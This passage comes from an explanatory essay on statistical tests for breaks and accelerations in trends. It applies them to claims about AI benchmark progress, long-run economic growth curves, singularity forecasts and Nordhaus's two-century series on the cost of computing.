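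F = [(SSE₀ − SSE₁)/2] / [SSE₁/(n − 4)].

Two lines always fit at least as well as one, because both could follow the single line. F is therefore the reduction in error per extra parameter (a second starting level and a second slope), divided by the remaining error per spare reading, meaning each reading beyond the four needed to fit two lines. If growth were steady, F would exceed its 5% critical value only one time in twenty, so an F above that value counts as evidence against steady growth.

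For example, a series might have yearly readings of 0.1, 0.9, 2.1, 2.9, 5.1, 6.9, 9.1 and 10.9 from year 0 to year 7. The readings rise by about 1 a year at first and about 2 a year later. The squared errors around a single fitted line sum to 2.77, compared with 0.064 when the first four and last four readings each get their own line. The F statistic is about 85, far above the critical value of 6.94 for a series this short.

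This result rejects steady growth, but it does not prove that anything happened at the chosen date. A change in a neighbouring year or a gradual curve can also produce a large F. For example, the squares 0, 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, 36 and 49 lie on a smooth curve, but splitting them in the middle gives an F of 40.

### A date found by searching

Often nobody has named a date beforehand. Richard Quandt's solution, also from 1960, was to calculate F at every candidate date and keep the largest value, as the makers of the statistics program EViews recount. But the largest of many values tends to be high even when growth is steady. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Tests at neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the true figure for a search is lower, and finding the right threshold took some difficult mathematics. Donald Andrews published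 a general solution in 1993. Andrews (2003), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, gives corrected critical values, including these for the 5% level:

| What may change | Date fixed beforehand | Search of the middle 70% of the series | Search of the middle 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One parameter | 3.79 | 8.68 | 9.71 |
| Two parameters, such as level and slope | 5.97 | 11.72 | 12.80 |

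These values are for F multiplied by the number of parameters that may change. Searching for the date roughly doubles the threshold. An analyst who searched the middle 70% but kept the fixed-date threshold of 5.97 would get false alarms far too often, since even a threshold of 10.00 produces them 10% of the time. Picking the date by eye from a finished chart is also a search, so it requires the higher threshold even if the analyst calculates F only once.

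There are too few readings near either end of a series to fit a second line, so Hansen recommends leaving the first and last 15% out of the search for a break. This makes the method hard to use for claims about AI, many of which concern the last year or two. Andrews devised another test for breaks near the end of a series. It measures how badly the overall trend fits the last few readings, then checks how often it fits earlier stretches of the same length as badly.

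The thresholds in the table also assume a long series and explanatory variables whose statistical behaviour stays constant. Calendar time does not meet the second condition, and the thresholds can be very misleading for short series. Hansen searched for a break in a model that forecasts US economic growth, using quarterly data from 1960 to 2011. Under Andrews's theory, the p-value was 0.008, meaning that a statistic that large would turn up less than 1% of the time if nothing had changed. Hansen then generated many artificial series with no break and ran the same search on each. The p-value rose to 0.106, and the break was no longer significant.

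Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, ran a search of this kind on AI models. Their benchmark tests how well a model designs and interprets experiments in AI research while a separate coding agent carries them out. A model's "compute multiplier" compares the computing time the best human expert needed to reach a given score with the time the model needed. They found a break at 11 December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2, with an F of 26.5. The multiplier doubled every 14 months before that date and every 3 months after it. Among 3,000 artificial series without a break, fewer than one in a thousand had a peak F that high.

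For the same models, Jaffe and Sherburn also compared final scores with the expert's, ignoring how much computing each had used. The largest F again came at GPT-5.2 but was only 7.2. Andrews's threshold on this scale is 5.86 (half of 11.72), so 7.2 would count as a break by his table. But Jaffe and Sherburn's simulations gave a p-value of 0.12, and they kept a single trend with a doubling time of 14.6 months.

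### More than one break

A series may change course several times. Bai and Perron (1998), in *Estimating and Testing Linear Models with Multiple Structural Changes*, developed tests for whether a series has any breaks and how many. The analyst can search for all the dates together or one at a time. To search one at a time, the analyst finds the best single break, splits the series there and tests each part for another. If there is a second break, the analyst re-estimates the first, because its date was originally estimated as if it were the only one.

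A computer can find the best dates for several breaks together without testing every combination. Three breaks can be placed in a series of 200 readings in about 1.3 million ways, but the series contains only about 20,000 stretches of consecutive readings. The computer fits a line to each stretch once and then assembles the best combination. Bai and Perron's program works this way, and Hansen notes that the number of line fits grows only with the square of the series length, however many breaks the analyst allows.

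Each extra break makes the lines fit better, even if it follows only noise, so the analyst has to test the number of breaks as well as their dates. A chart divided into four eras always fits the data at least as well as the same chart with one boundary removed, so a better fit alone does not justify a fourth era.

### How well the data locate the date

A significant break can still have a very uncertain date. A plot of the squared errors against every candidate date shows how well the data locate the break. If the plot forms a shallow basin rather than a sharp V, many dates fit almost as well as the best one. In Hansen's growth example, the lowest point was the last quarter of 1980, but the basin was shallow. One standard method gave a 90% interval from 1979 to 1982. Another, designed for small and moderate breaks, gave an interval from 1981 to 2011, which excluded the best-fitting date.

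The bootstrap gives an interval for the break date by imitating the collection of new data. The analyst draws a new dataset at random from the original, allowing repeats, then runs the whole search again and records the date. After a thousand rounds, the spread of dates shows how much the estimated date depends on chance. Jaffe and Sherburn resampled their benchmark's tasks and then the models' runs on each task. The break fell on GPT-5.2's release in 48% of the samples and on GPT-5.4's in 20%, and most of the rest fell on other nearby releases.

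Uncertainty about the date also makes the estimated growth rates on either side less certain. With the date held fixed, Jaffe and Sherburn's 95% interval for the recent doubling time was 2.3 to 4.8 months. It widened to 1.7 to 5.0 months when they chose the date again in each sample. Many published intervals don't account for this uncertainty. For example, *The kinematics of global warming* (2026) fits a break near 2014 to temperature records and gives intervals that treat the selected date as fixed.

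### A corner or a curve

The earlier example of the squares shows that a break test can report a date for a break in a series that has none. Vera-Valdés (2026), in *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends*, proves more generally that if the true trend curves smoothly upwards, a search for a break will almost certainly report one once the series is long enough. For a series that follows a parabola, the best place to split is always the middle, so the supposed break moves six months later for every year of data added. In a real series, this kind of movement is a useful warning that the trend may be a smooth curve.

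Analysts need to compare a line whose slope changes abruptly with a smooth curve as well as with a straight line. They commonly use the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). For a model with k parameters fitted to n readings, the BIC is n ln(SSE/n) + k ln n, up to a constant that is the same for every model, where SSE is the sum of squared errors. A closer fit lowers the first term, each added parameter raises the second, and the model with the lowest total is preferred. With eight readings, each parameter adds 2.08 to the total.

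Cross-validation is a more direct check. The analyst leaves out each reading in turn, fits the model to the others, and predicts the missing one. Here are both measures for the eight readings, together with each model's forecast for the year after the series ends. The kinked line has four parameters because the date of the kink counts as one.

| Model | Parameters | Squared errors | BIC | Typical error for an omitted reading | Forecast for year 8 |
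|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One straight line | 2 | 2.77 | −4.3 | 0.84 | 11.9 |
| Smooth quadratic | 3 | 0.39 | −17.9 | 0.41 | 13.7 |
| Line with a kink at year 3 | 4 | 0.076 | −29.0 | 0.16 | 13.0 |

The kinked line does best on both measures, as expected, because the readings come from a trend that turns at year 3, with 0.1 added or subtracted. But the quadratic, which singles out no date, achieves 88% of the kinked line's reduction in squared errors. Most of the evidence against the straight line is therefore evidence of curvature, and only the remaining improvement favours a corner. Moving the kink a year earlier or later raises the squared errors to about 0.65, worse than the quadratic.

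That clear result depends on unusually clean data. If the wobble is 0.5 instead of 0.1, the BIC is 0.2 for the straight line, −3.0 for the quadratic and −3.2 for the kinked line. The underlying trend still has a corner at year 3, but the last two scores are too close to distinguish a corner from a curve. Benchmark results for AI models are usually noisier than the clean version of this example, and many series include only one or two dozen models.

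BIC may also penalize the kinked line too little. Counting the kink's date as one parameter is arguably not enough, because the freedom to put the kink anywhere gives the model more opportunity to fit noise than an ordinary extra parameter does. This makes no difference in the clean example, where the kinked line would still have the better BIC if its date counted as three parameters.

Climate researchers have had a similar dispute over whether global warming is speeding up. Vera-Valdés analysed five temperature records from 1970 to 2025, allowing for El Niño and the solar cycle. A quadratic trend outperformed a constant warming rate by 41 to 106 BIC points, and a gentler curve outperformed the constant rate by 30 to 84. But when he extended the two curves to 2050, their uncertainty bands overlapped. The data were enough to show that warming had accelerated, but not which kind of curve it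 would follow.

The choice of model can also settle a question that the data leave open. A kinked line has no acceleration except at the kink, so an analyst who fits one will always conclude that growth is now steady. *The kinematics of global warming* makes this point about its own kinked model, whose reported acceleration of zero comes from the formula, not the temperatures. Similarly, fitting an AI trend with one doubling time before a break and another after it cannot show whether the doubling time is still shrinking.

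### Ways for hindsight to enter

All these thresholds assume that the analyst would have run the same test whatever the data looked like. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, explain why this assumption often fails even for honest researchers. They write T(y; φ) for a test of data y whose details φ the researcher chose in advance. In practice, researchers often run T(y; φ(y)), where the details depend on the data. Even if they run only one test, different data would have led them to a different one, so the p-value no longer has its usual meaning.

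Someone who notices a bend in 2024 may reasonably start the chart in 2020, use a logarithmic axis and test for a break in 2024. But if the bend had come in 2022, the same person would probably have started the chart earlier and tested for a break in 2022, and might have found the result just as convincing.

Whether a test finds a break can depend on the choice of measure alone. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn reported a highly significant break in compute efficiency but none in final scores, for the same models on the same tasks. Reporting only the break in compute efficiency would have been accurate but would have misled readers about how broad the change was.

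The result of a test also depends on the first and last dates of the data. Vera-Valdés tried starting years between 1955 and 1980, and the set of temperature records that showed significant acceleration changed with the starting year. He also repeated his main test as each month of data was added, 432 times for each record. In NASA's record, the ordinary p-value stayed below 5% from March 2016 onward. After he corrected for the repeated testing, the first significant result came in September 2023, seven and a half years later. People who check a chart of AI progress after every model release are running a similar series of tests, usually without a correction.

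An unusual reading changes a fitted slope most when it falls at the end of a short segment. In a line fitted to four yearly readings, raising the last one by 1 adds 0.3 a year to the slope, three times as much as raising the one before it. If an analyst drops an outlier only after seeing that it hides a break, or adds a segment to fit it, that decision also depends on the data.

Many charts of AI progress show only record-setting models. That suits the question of what the best available system can do, but records can climb faster just because there are more attempts. Suppose the quality of new models follows the same bell curve every year. On average, the best of five models will be 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of fifty will be 2.2 above it. Going from five releases a year to fifty would therefore raise the record considerably even if the typical model had not improved.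 A chart of records also keeps lucky results and leaves out unlucky ones.

Release dates are also very uneven. Of the 17 models in the *TasteVal* trend, six came out in the two and a half years before the break and eleven in the about ten months after it. An ordinary line fit weights each model equally, so a few crowded months can affect the result more than several sparse years. Successive versions from one company may also share data and methods, in which case the eleven models provide less independent evidence than eleven unrelated models would.

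Historians and database compilers are more likely to know about famous early systems than ordinary ones, while for recent years they can collect both. Adding ordinary systems only for recent years lowers the later part of the trend and can hide a real acceleration, but adding obscure record-holders for just those years can create a false one. Better records may also change the scatter around a trend, which is a different kind of break from a change in the trend itself. In Hansen's data, the break in the forecasting relationship was no longer significant under simulation, but a fall in the volatility of growth around 1983 remained highly significant.

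Finally, it is easy to find a plausible cause for almost any date, because the field has a notable release every few weeks. Jaffe and Sherburn considered only model releases as candidate dates, so any break they found would have coincided with a release. That was a sensible way to search, but it means the coincidence with GPT-5.2 is no evidence that GPT-5.2 caused the change.

### The early part of an S-curve

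Finding out when exponential growth will end is harder than finding a past break. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, explain the difficulty using the equation for logistic growth,

dy/dt = k(1 − y/L)y,

where k is the initial growth rate and L the ceiling. When y is small compared with L, the term in brackets is close to 1 and the equation is almost the same as the one for exponential growth, dy/dt = ky. Early data therefore reveal k but very little about L.

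Suppose one quantity has a ceiling of 100 and another a ceiling of 1,000, and both start out growing at 40% a year. When each reaches 5, the first is growing at 38% a year and the second at 39.8%. Although the second ceiling is ten times as high, an analyst would have to detect a difference of 1.8 percentage points in noisy data to tell the two apart.

More precise data may not help to estimate the ceiling either, because an S-curve need not be logistic. Sandberg and colleagues describe a curve that grows exactly exponentially until it reaches half its ceiling and only then begins to slow. Even infinitely many perfect readings taken before that point contain no information about the ceiling. They also simulated two epidemics that differed in immunity and incubation period. The case counts matched for 18 days and then diverged sharply.

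A logistic curve fitted to early data will give an estimate of the ceiling, but often a poor one. Sandberg and colleagues found that such fits tend to put the midpoint close to the present, and therefore the ceiling at about twice the current level. Forecasts of peak oil have often gone wrong in this way. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world production would peak between 1985 and 2000, and later forecasters kept predicting an imminent peak while production continued to rise. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) reports an extremely wide confidence region for the ceiling when the data stop before the late stage of growth.

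A good fit to an exponential or an S-curve is therefore weak evidence of whether growth will continue or soon stop. This applies to rival forecasts from the same AI data. For example, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits an S-curve to METR's task lengths instead of an exponential. Knowledge from outside the series can help. A percentage test score cannot exceed 100%, for instance, but when it will level off still depends on the shape of the curve.

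### Checks for a claimed break

A claim that a trend changed is much stronger if someone named the date before seeing the data. A researcher who thinks that reasoning models changed the trend could name September 2024, when OpenAI released the first one, and test only that date. But this is hard to do honestly with a series whose shape everyone already knows. Gelman and Loken admit in *The Statistical Crisis in Science* (American Scientist, 2014) that registering a plan in advance means little for public data that researchers have studied many times. A date found on one benchmark can still serve as a prediction for another benchmark that nobody has run yet.

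Researchers can also decide beforehand how large a change must be to count. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports a 1.95-fold speed-up from April 2024, just short of the twofold threshold it uses. This near miss is more informative than a result that passes a threshold chosen to fit it.

The case for a sudden break also needs a comparison with smooth curves, using the same data and the same scale. Jaffe and Sherburn note that the errors around their single line are positive at both ends and negative in the middle. Either a sudden break or a gradual rise in the growth rate would produce this pattern. Their F test compares one line with two, so its tiny p-value is strong evidence against a constant rate but much weaker evidence for a change in a particular month.

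Removing data points shows whether a result depends on a few models. When Jaffe and Sherburn dropped their two newest models, a significant break remained in 82% of the bootstrap samples, compared with at least 91% under every other change they tried. The recent doubling time hardly changed. Those two models therefore contribute noticeably to the evidence for an acceleration, but the finding does not rest on them alone.

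The most convincing check is to predict data that did not exist when the analyst chose the model. The psychologist Brian Nosek and two colleagues found a large link between political extremism and how people perceive shades of grey. Before publishing, they repeated the study with a fixed plan and a large new sample. Their first estimate implied a 99% chance that the second result would also be significant, but it was not (p = 0.59).

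For trends in AI, new data come from new models. In the worked example, the quadratic and the kinked line differ by 0.7 in their forecasts for year 8. The wobble is only 0.1, so a single reading that year would probably be enough to choose between them. *TasteVal* allows a similar test. Its best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, has a compute multiplier of 2.3. If the multiplier keeps doubling every 3 months, the best model a year later should have a multiplier of about 37. If the doubling time returns to 14 months, it should be about 4.

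## Growth curves drawn through centuries of milestones

The tests for a break need a series of measurements, which does not exist for most of history. Writers who study very long periods have instead used lists of notable events or estimates of how much people produced in the distant past. They fit one curve to thousands or even billions of years and extend it by a few decades. These curves have reached infinity in 2004, 2026, 2029 and 2047, depending on the data and the formula.

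### Kurzweil's countdown

The inventor Ray Kurzweil published the best-known of these charts, *Countdown to Singularity*, in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. It runs from the first life on Earth through mammals, stone tools, agriculture and writing to the computer. The horizontal axis shows how many years ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next event on the list. Both axes are logarithmic, and the points lie close to a straight diagonal line.

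Kurzweil inferred that change has been accelerating for billions of years, first in biology and then in technology, and that the intervals between milestones will keep shrinking. He expected a "singularity", a transformation of human life by machine intelligence, around 2045. His separate chart of computing price and performance is a different kind of evidence because it uses measurements.

In his notes, Kurzweil cites specialist sources for the dates, such as a 2004 paper in *Science* on traces of life in ancient lava, but he gives no rule there for choosing the events. The shape of the chart depends mostly on which events are chosen.

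### Why the points form a line

Here are eight invented dates. They follow no theory of progress and are only spread loosely over the powers of ten.

| Years ago | Years to the next event | Interval as a share of the event's age |
|---|---|---|
| 700,000 | 450,000 | 64% |
| 250,000 | 210,000 | 84% |
| 40,000 | 31,000 | 78% |
| 9,000 | 7,000 | 78% |
| 2,000 | 1,400 | 70% |
| 600 | 520 | 87% |
| 80 | 68 | 85% |
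| 12 | – | – |

On Kurzweil's axes, a straight line accounts for 99.9% of the variation in these intervals. Each interval is the event's age multiplied by the share in the last column, so its logarithm is the sum of the logarithms of the age and the share. The shares vary only from 64% to 87%, which moves a point by less than a fifth of an order of magnitude on a chart almost four orders wide. No interval can exceed the event's age, so no point lies above the diagonal, where interval and age are equal. A point falls far below the diagonal only if two ancient events are close together, and people who write short lists tend to merge such pairs into one.

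A list like this could come from a history without acceleration. Suppose something equally important had happened every ten years for a million years. A complete list would plot as a flat line, with ten years between events. A writer who kept only one or two events from each power of ten in years before the present would get the diagonal from the same history. A writer could easily choose events this way, because most older evidence has disappeared and recent inventions look distinct to the people who use them.

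The slope of the line doesn't measure how much faster change became. This doesn't rule out acceleration, and hardly anyone would deny that more changed between 1800 and 2000 than in a typical two centuries of the Stone Age.

The chart also can hardly show a slowdown near the present. If an event happened fifty years ago, the interval between it and the next event on the chart cannot be longer than fifty years. If nothing comparable has followed it, the interval cannot be plotted at all, unless the compiler counts the present as an event.

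### Fifteen lists by other people

Accused of picking convenient events, Kurzweil responded by combining fifteen lists made by others. The physicist Theodore Modis had written two of them and gathered the other thirteen from sources such as Carl Sagan, the American Museum of Natural History and the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. Plotted together, the events on the fifteen lists also scatter around a diagonal.

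This answers the suspicion that Kurzweil chose the events to suit his thesis, but not the larger objection that all the compilers looked back from roughly the same date, with far better records of recent times. Combining their lists does not average out a bias they share. The lists are also less independent than they look, since Modis supplied the exact dates for three of the thirteen and two others come from the same symposium volume. Modis's own two lists, a year apart, put the start of agriculture at 10,000 and at 19,200 years ago.

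Individual lists can look quite different from the combined chart. Sagan's list has ten consecutive intervals of 400 to 500 years, from the first dynasties of the Near East to the present. That stretch alone would suggest that history moves at a steady pace. The *Britannica* list goes from the arrival of modern humans, 100,000 years ago, to "present", leaving out agriculture, writing and industry.

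Modis distanced himself from the conclusion that Kurzweil drew from Modis's data, according to a note on the chart copied by the wiki site 3rabica. He argued that the same record fits an S-curve. Both readings can fit because an S-curve's ceiling is hard to estimate from early data.

The accelerating version is not even exponential, though Kurzweil calls it that. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, could not trace the data behind Kurzweil's first chart, so he analysed Modis's later list. He turned each interval into a rate, one divided by the years to the next event, and fitted

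rate = 2.054/(2029 − t),

where t is the calendar year. This is a hyperbola that reaches infinity in 2029. Each interval is a little under half the time remaining, so every milestone roughly halves the countdown. The fit explains 99.9% of the variation, and Korotayev takes it as a sign of a real law of evolution. The invented dates above do equally well.

He has a better argument in a list by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov, who used different sources, did not know of Modis's list, and arrived at 2027. But both men compiled their lists shortly after 2000, and both curves end soon afterwards. The end date depends on the last few entries, because moving an event from a million years ago by a few centuries makes no visible difference. If Modis's 2002 list is measured back from its Renaissance entry instead of from 2000, the five preceding events fall 9,500, 4,500, 2,000, 1,500 and 175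 years earlier, and the intervals that follow them are 5,000, 2,500, 500, 1,325 and 175 years. These points also form a rough diagonal, but they converge on about 1500.

Starting from the list's last entry, the internet and the human genome in about 1995, the formula predicts further milestones around 2012, 2020, 2024 and late 2026. AI has enough notable releases to fit almost any schedule, so matching the first three dates to AlexNet, the language model GPT-3 and the first reasoning model is poor evidence for the curve. Korotayev himself expects no explosion in 2029 and thinks the date more likely marks an inflection point, after which global change slows down.

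### Hanson's sequence of growth modes

Estimates of past output at least describe one quantity throughout. The economist Robin Hanson used world product, the value of everything people produce in a year, and divided its history into growth regimes, which he called modes. He fitted 54 estimates covering two million years in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, last revised December 2000). Most came from the economic historian Brad De Long, who had inferred early output from population. For the period before 10,000 BC, Hanson substituted two more recent population estimates.

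He first tried a plain sum of exponentials. In such a sum, a fast-growing sector can exist for a long time without affecting the total, then overtake the rest and set the pace. The fit needed four terms, one of which had no obvious historical meaning. He then combined the terms with a formula that economists call constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

total = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a).

Here x and y are the old and new modes. When a = 1, the formula is their sum. A larger a makes the transition more abrupt, and a value near zero spreads it over centuries. His fit gave a = 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming and a = 0.094 for the change from farming to industry.

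| Mode | Doubling time, plain sum | Largest term from | Doubling time, CES | Largest term from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The two versions fit almost equally well, with average errors of 1.8% and 1.7%, but their dates for the takeover by industry are 117 years apart. The later date requires counting much of the modern non-farming economy as part of the "farming" mode. The date therefore depends more on the choice of formula than on any fact about the industrial revolution.

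Hanson then estimated how fast another mode might grow. In the CES version, farming doubled output about 246 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 144 times as fast as farming. He took a third ratio from animal evolution, where the largest brain size had doubled every 34 million years; hunting doubled output 152 times as fast as that. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by each ratio gives a next doubling time of 1.3, 2.3 or 2.2 weeks. These estimates agree closely, but only two of the ratios compare economies, and three cases are too few to show how widely such ratios vary. The plain sum gave a next doubling time between 18 days and four years.

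In June 1998, in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, Hanson expected the next growth mode to have a doubling time between one month and four years. In the final version, he wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a mode with a doubling time measured in days. His dates for its arrival were even less precise. If each mode lasts for as many doublings of output as earlier economic modes did, the next was already due in 1976 or 1996. Other ways of counting gave dates from 2067 to 2120.

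He did test the models on data that stopped in 1900. The plain sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and it grew 37-fold. The CES version, which he preferred, predicted only 22-fold. This was a serious check, but he had chosen exponential modes already knowing how the twentieth century went, and choices like that make such tests look better than they are.

Later growth is a fairer test. The CES parameters imply a doubling time of about 14 years in 2000, falling to 12.5 by 2020, so output should have grown about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) reports that it only doubled. The plain sum implied 2.4-fold growth, which was closer but still too high.

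### One accelerating process

A rival tradition describes growth without dividing it into separate modes. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer argued that a larger population produces more ideas, that better technology feeds more people, and that growth therefore speeds up as population rises. In this account, the agricultural and industrial revolutions are fluctuations around one long acceleration.

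The equation is growth rate = s × yᴮ, where y is the size of the population or economy and s is a constant. Growth is exponential if B is 0 and hyperbolic if B is above 0. Kremer's estimates of B for population were close to 1, so the growth rate rises roughly in proportion to the number of people. Von Foerster's 1960 curve follows the same equation and has its singularity on Friday 13 November 2026.

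Roodman, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, rebuilt the model with random shocks at every moment, which made actual history one of many possible paths. Fitting it to world product since 10,000 BC, he estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, which means that each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%. The median simulated economy reaches infinity in 2047, and almost all reach it eventually. Roodman takes this as a sign that the model leaves something out, such as natural resources, and does not expect infinite output. In one simulation that includes resource depletion, output takes off and then collapses to zero.

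The date also depends on the data. When he adds estimates back to a million BC, it is 2041 if he uses figures for every tenth year after 1950 and 2060 if he uses figures for every year. It is 2022 when he ends the series in 2000 and switches to De Long's figures for early output, and 2175 when he uses population alone.

He also reports that output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was high compared with the model's predictions from earlier data, and that growth since 1960 has fallen increasingly short of its predictions. The errors run in the same direction for decades at a time, which independent shocks should rarely produce. So the model captures the broad acceleration but does poorly in the two periods when a historian would most want to date a break.

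Hanson had also tried a hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004 and had an average error of 10%, compared with 1.8% for his four exponentials. The comparison favors the exponentials because the hyperbola had far fewer parameters. Hanson's hyperbola was also a smooth curve against calendar time, whereas Roodman's model predicts each observation from the previous one and so allows for plagues and other accidents.

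### Whether the ancient data can decide

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Garfinkel checked the sources for early growth and found very little support for a long-standing hyperbolic trend. As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC derive from one speculative paragraph in a much older book. He considers a single change of regime around the industrial revolution at least as consistent with the evidence as a hyperbolic trend.

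Much of the population data comes from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, which Kremer, De Long and Roodman all used. Guinnane (2023) calls many of its estimates little more than guesses. McEvedy and Jones write in the introduction that "we haven't just pulled the figures out of the sky. Well, not often." Worse, they often inferred a region's population from their view of its economy. De Long then inferred output from population growth, and Roodman filled gaps before 1500 by assuming that income per person rose with population. A curve fitted to such figures partly reproduces the assumptions used to produce them.

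The oldest figures are even less reliable. One of Hanson's two replacement figures, half a million people around 750,000 BC, seems to rest on an arithmetic error. Roodman multiplied the original source's land area by its population density and got 9.65 million.

Garfinkel also fitted the growth equation to population data that ended in 1700. The interval for B ran from about −0.2 to 0.5, which excludes Kremer's value of 1 but includes both zero and values that would still lead to a singularity. Roodman pressed this distinction in the discussion under *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* The full series does give a B clearly above zero, but so would a history with a single jump, from no growth before 1700 to a steady 2% a year afterwards, so a hyperbolic fit can show smooth acceleration where there was none. Break tests have the opposite problem, since they can find a date in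 a smooth curve.

In the same discussion Paul Christiano, an AI researcher more sympathetic to the hyperbola, showed how much depends on the population estimate for AD 1. If population grew fivefold between then and 1700, the same rate over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it 13,000 times. That is far too much, so growth must have accelerated before the Industrial Revolution. But if population only doubled between AD 1 and 1500, the same calculation gives a hundredfold rise over the earlier period, which is quite plausible. An error of roughly a factor of two in one ancient estimate could remove most of the evidence for acceleration between the two revolutions.

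Christiano still prefers continuous acceleration, partly because a model with three exponentials needs more parameters and fits the centuries after 1500 badly. Garfinkel replies that those centuries are a poor test, since crops from the Americas gave population a boost that may never recur. He adds that foraging, farming and industrial societies seem to grow by different means, and he considers the two accounts about equally plausible. That seems right for the period before 1500, where the choice depends mostly on prior beliefs. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, which defends the accelerating pattern, also calls the fit reasonable but ambiguous.

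Some economists find linear growth in the same centuries. In *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2023) found that total factor productivity, the output that a given amount of labour and capital yields, grows by constant amounts. For the distant past, he found that the best description is a series of linear stretches, with larger yearly gains starting around 1650, 1830 and 1930. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) find that professional forecasts also match the linear pattern. Productivity is only one component of output, so its linear growth is compatible with rapid growth in total output. Linear, exponential and hyperbolic curves therefore all have serious defenders as descriptions of long-run economic history.

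### Dating a change in AI

Claims about AI often concern a particular month, but the long historical record is far too coarse to date events that precisely. Roodman's preferred series has one observation per decade after 1950, and the standard error on his estimated explosion date is eight years even if the model is correct. Hanson's two fits give dates more than a century apart for a transition that has already happened.

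A change would also show up late in world product. Suppose an automated sector makes up 0.1% of the economy and doubles every year. It adds about a tenth of a percentage point to growth, too little to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. It needs nearly seven more years to reach 10% of the economy, when it would add an obvious ten points. A flat growth rate today is therefore weak evidence against a recent break in AI.

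The long curves are more useful for judging how surprising a large change would be. World growth has sped up greatly before, whether in jumps or continuously, so the assumption that the present rate is permanent needs a defence. Roodman points out that the jumps imply much the same outcome as the hyperbola. If a mode with a doubling time of 2.3 weeks lasted nine doublings, it would be over in about 21 weeks, and a successor 150 times faster would last a day. Christiano summarises what history implies about a coming take-off as "maybe, maybe not", and the data do not support a much firmer conclusion.

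Hanson also suggested where to look for a new growth regime before it shows up in world product. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since roughly 1750, when world product still took about a century to double. If science drove the industrial mode, that mode's eventual pace was visible in the growth of journals long before the whole economy reached it. His candidate for the driver of the next regime was computer hardware, which had been doubling every one to two years for decades, with speeds and prices recorded at the time.

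## Two centuries of computing speed and cost

Computing hardware has a much better record than world product, because people timed and priced many of the machines when they were new. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), the economist William Nordhaus assembled one of the longest series, covering 253 devices up to 2006. He found that the cost of calculation barely fell before the 1940s and fell very fast afterwards. This is the best evidence in the history of computing for the popular story that slow progress suddenly became exponential.

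### A common unit for clerks and computers

Nordhaus measures computing power in multiples of a person with pencil and paper who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply two in 80 seconds. Mechanical calculators did little except add, so he rated them mainly on addition time. If a device could not multiply, he assumed its operator would add repeatedly. In a 1909 comparison by Burroughs, which made adding machines, a clerk needed nine minutes to add columns of figures by hand and a minute and a half by machine. His evidence for the abacus came from licensing exams and a 1946 contest in Tokyo, where a Japanese champion beat the US Army's best calculator operator in Japan. The champion was about 4.5 times as fast as a person calculating by hand, but people with the lowest grade of license were only about 10% faster.

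For machines that could do more than add, he could use a formula by the roboticist Hans Moravec:

power = [6 + log₂(memory) + word length/2] / [(7 × addition time + multiplication time)/8].

The numerator estimates the information in each operation. The denominator is the average time per operation, assuming additions are seven times as common as multiplications. For the decades after the Second World War, Nordhaus relied mostly on a similar formula that also counted input and output time. For recent machines, he relied mostly on benchmarks such as SPEC, which time a set of real programs. He then linked these measures into one index. To get costs, he spread each machine's price over its working life and added operating expenses.

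Errors could build up in an index with so many links, so he checked it against an ordinary Dell computer. The computer did 100 billion multiplications in 60 seconds and a trillion additions in 315 seconds, which made it 470 billion times as powerful as a person by Moravec's formula. The index gave 410 billion, which is close, though the check covers only arithmetic. Modern benchmarks agree less well. On the same 30 personal computers, performance per dollar rose 46% a year by one benchmark and 27% by another.

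### The break in the 1940s

Between 1850 and 2006, the cost of a calculation fell by a factor of about 7 trillion after inflation, an average of 21% more computing per dollar each year. This average fits neither the early period nor the later one. Nordhaus fitted a line whose slope could change in 1945 and every ten years after that. Here are his results, converted from logarithmic rates to ordinary yearly growth.

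| Period | Growth in computing per dollar | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% a year | 115 years |
| 1945–1955 | 57% | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | 53% | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | 44% | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | 24% | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | 110% | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | 84% | 1.1 years |

The estimated rate before 1945 has a standard error of 1.0 percentage point, so the true rate could easily be zero. When Nordhaus compared the typical machines of successive periods, he got gains of around 3% a year, close to those of the whole economy. His best estimate for a single break was 1944, but neighbouring years fitted almost as well.

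The early data are poor. Nordhaus had information on 32 technologies from before 1940 and considered both the performance and price data reasonably reliable for only 12. Estimates for early machines differ by as much as a factor of three. An error that large at one end of a fifty-year series changes the growth rate by about two percentage points, enough to eliminate most of the pre-war growth or nearly double it.

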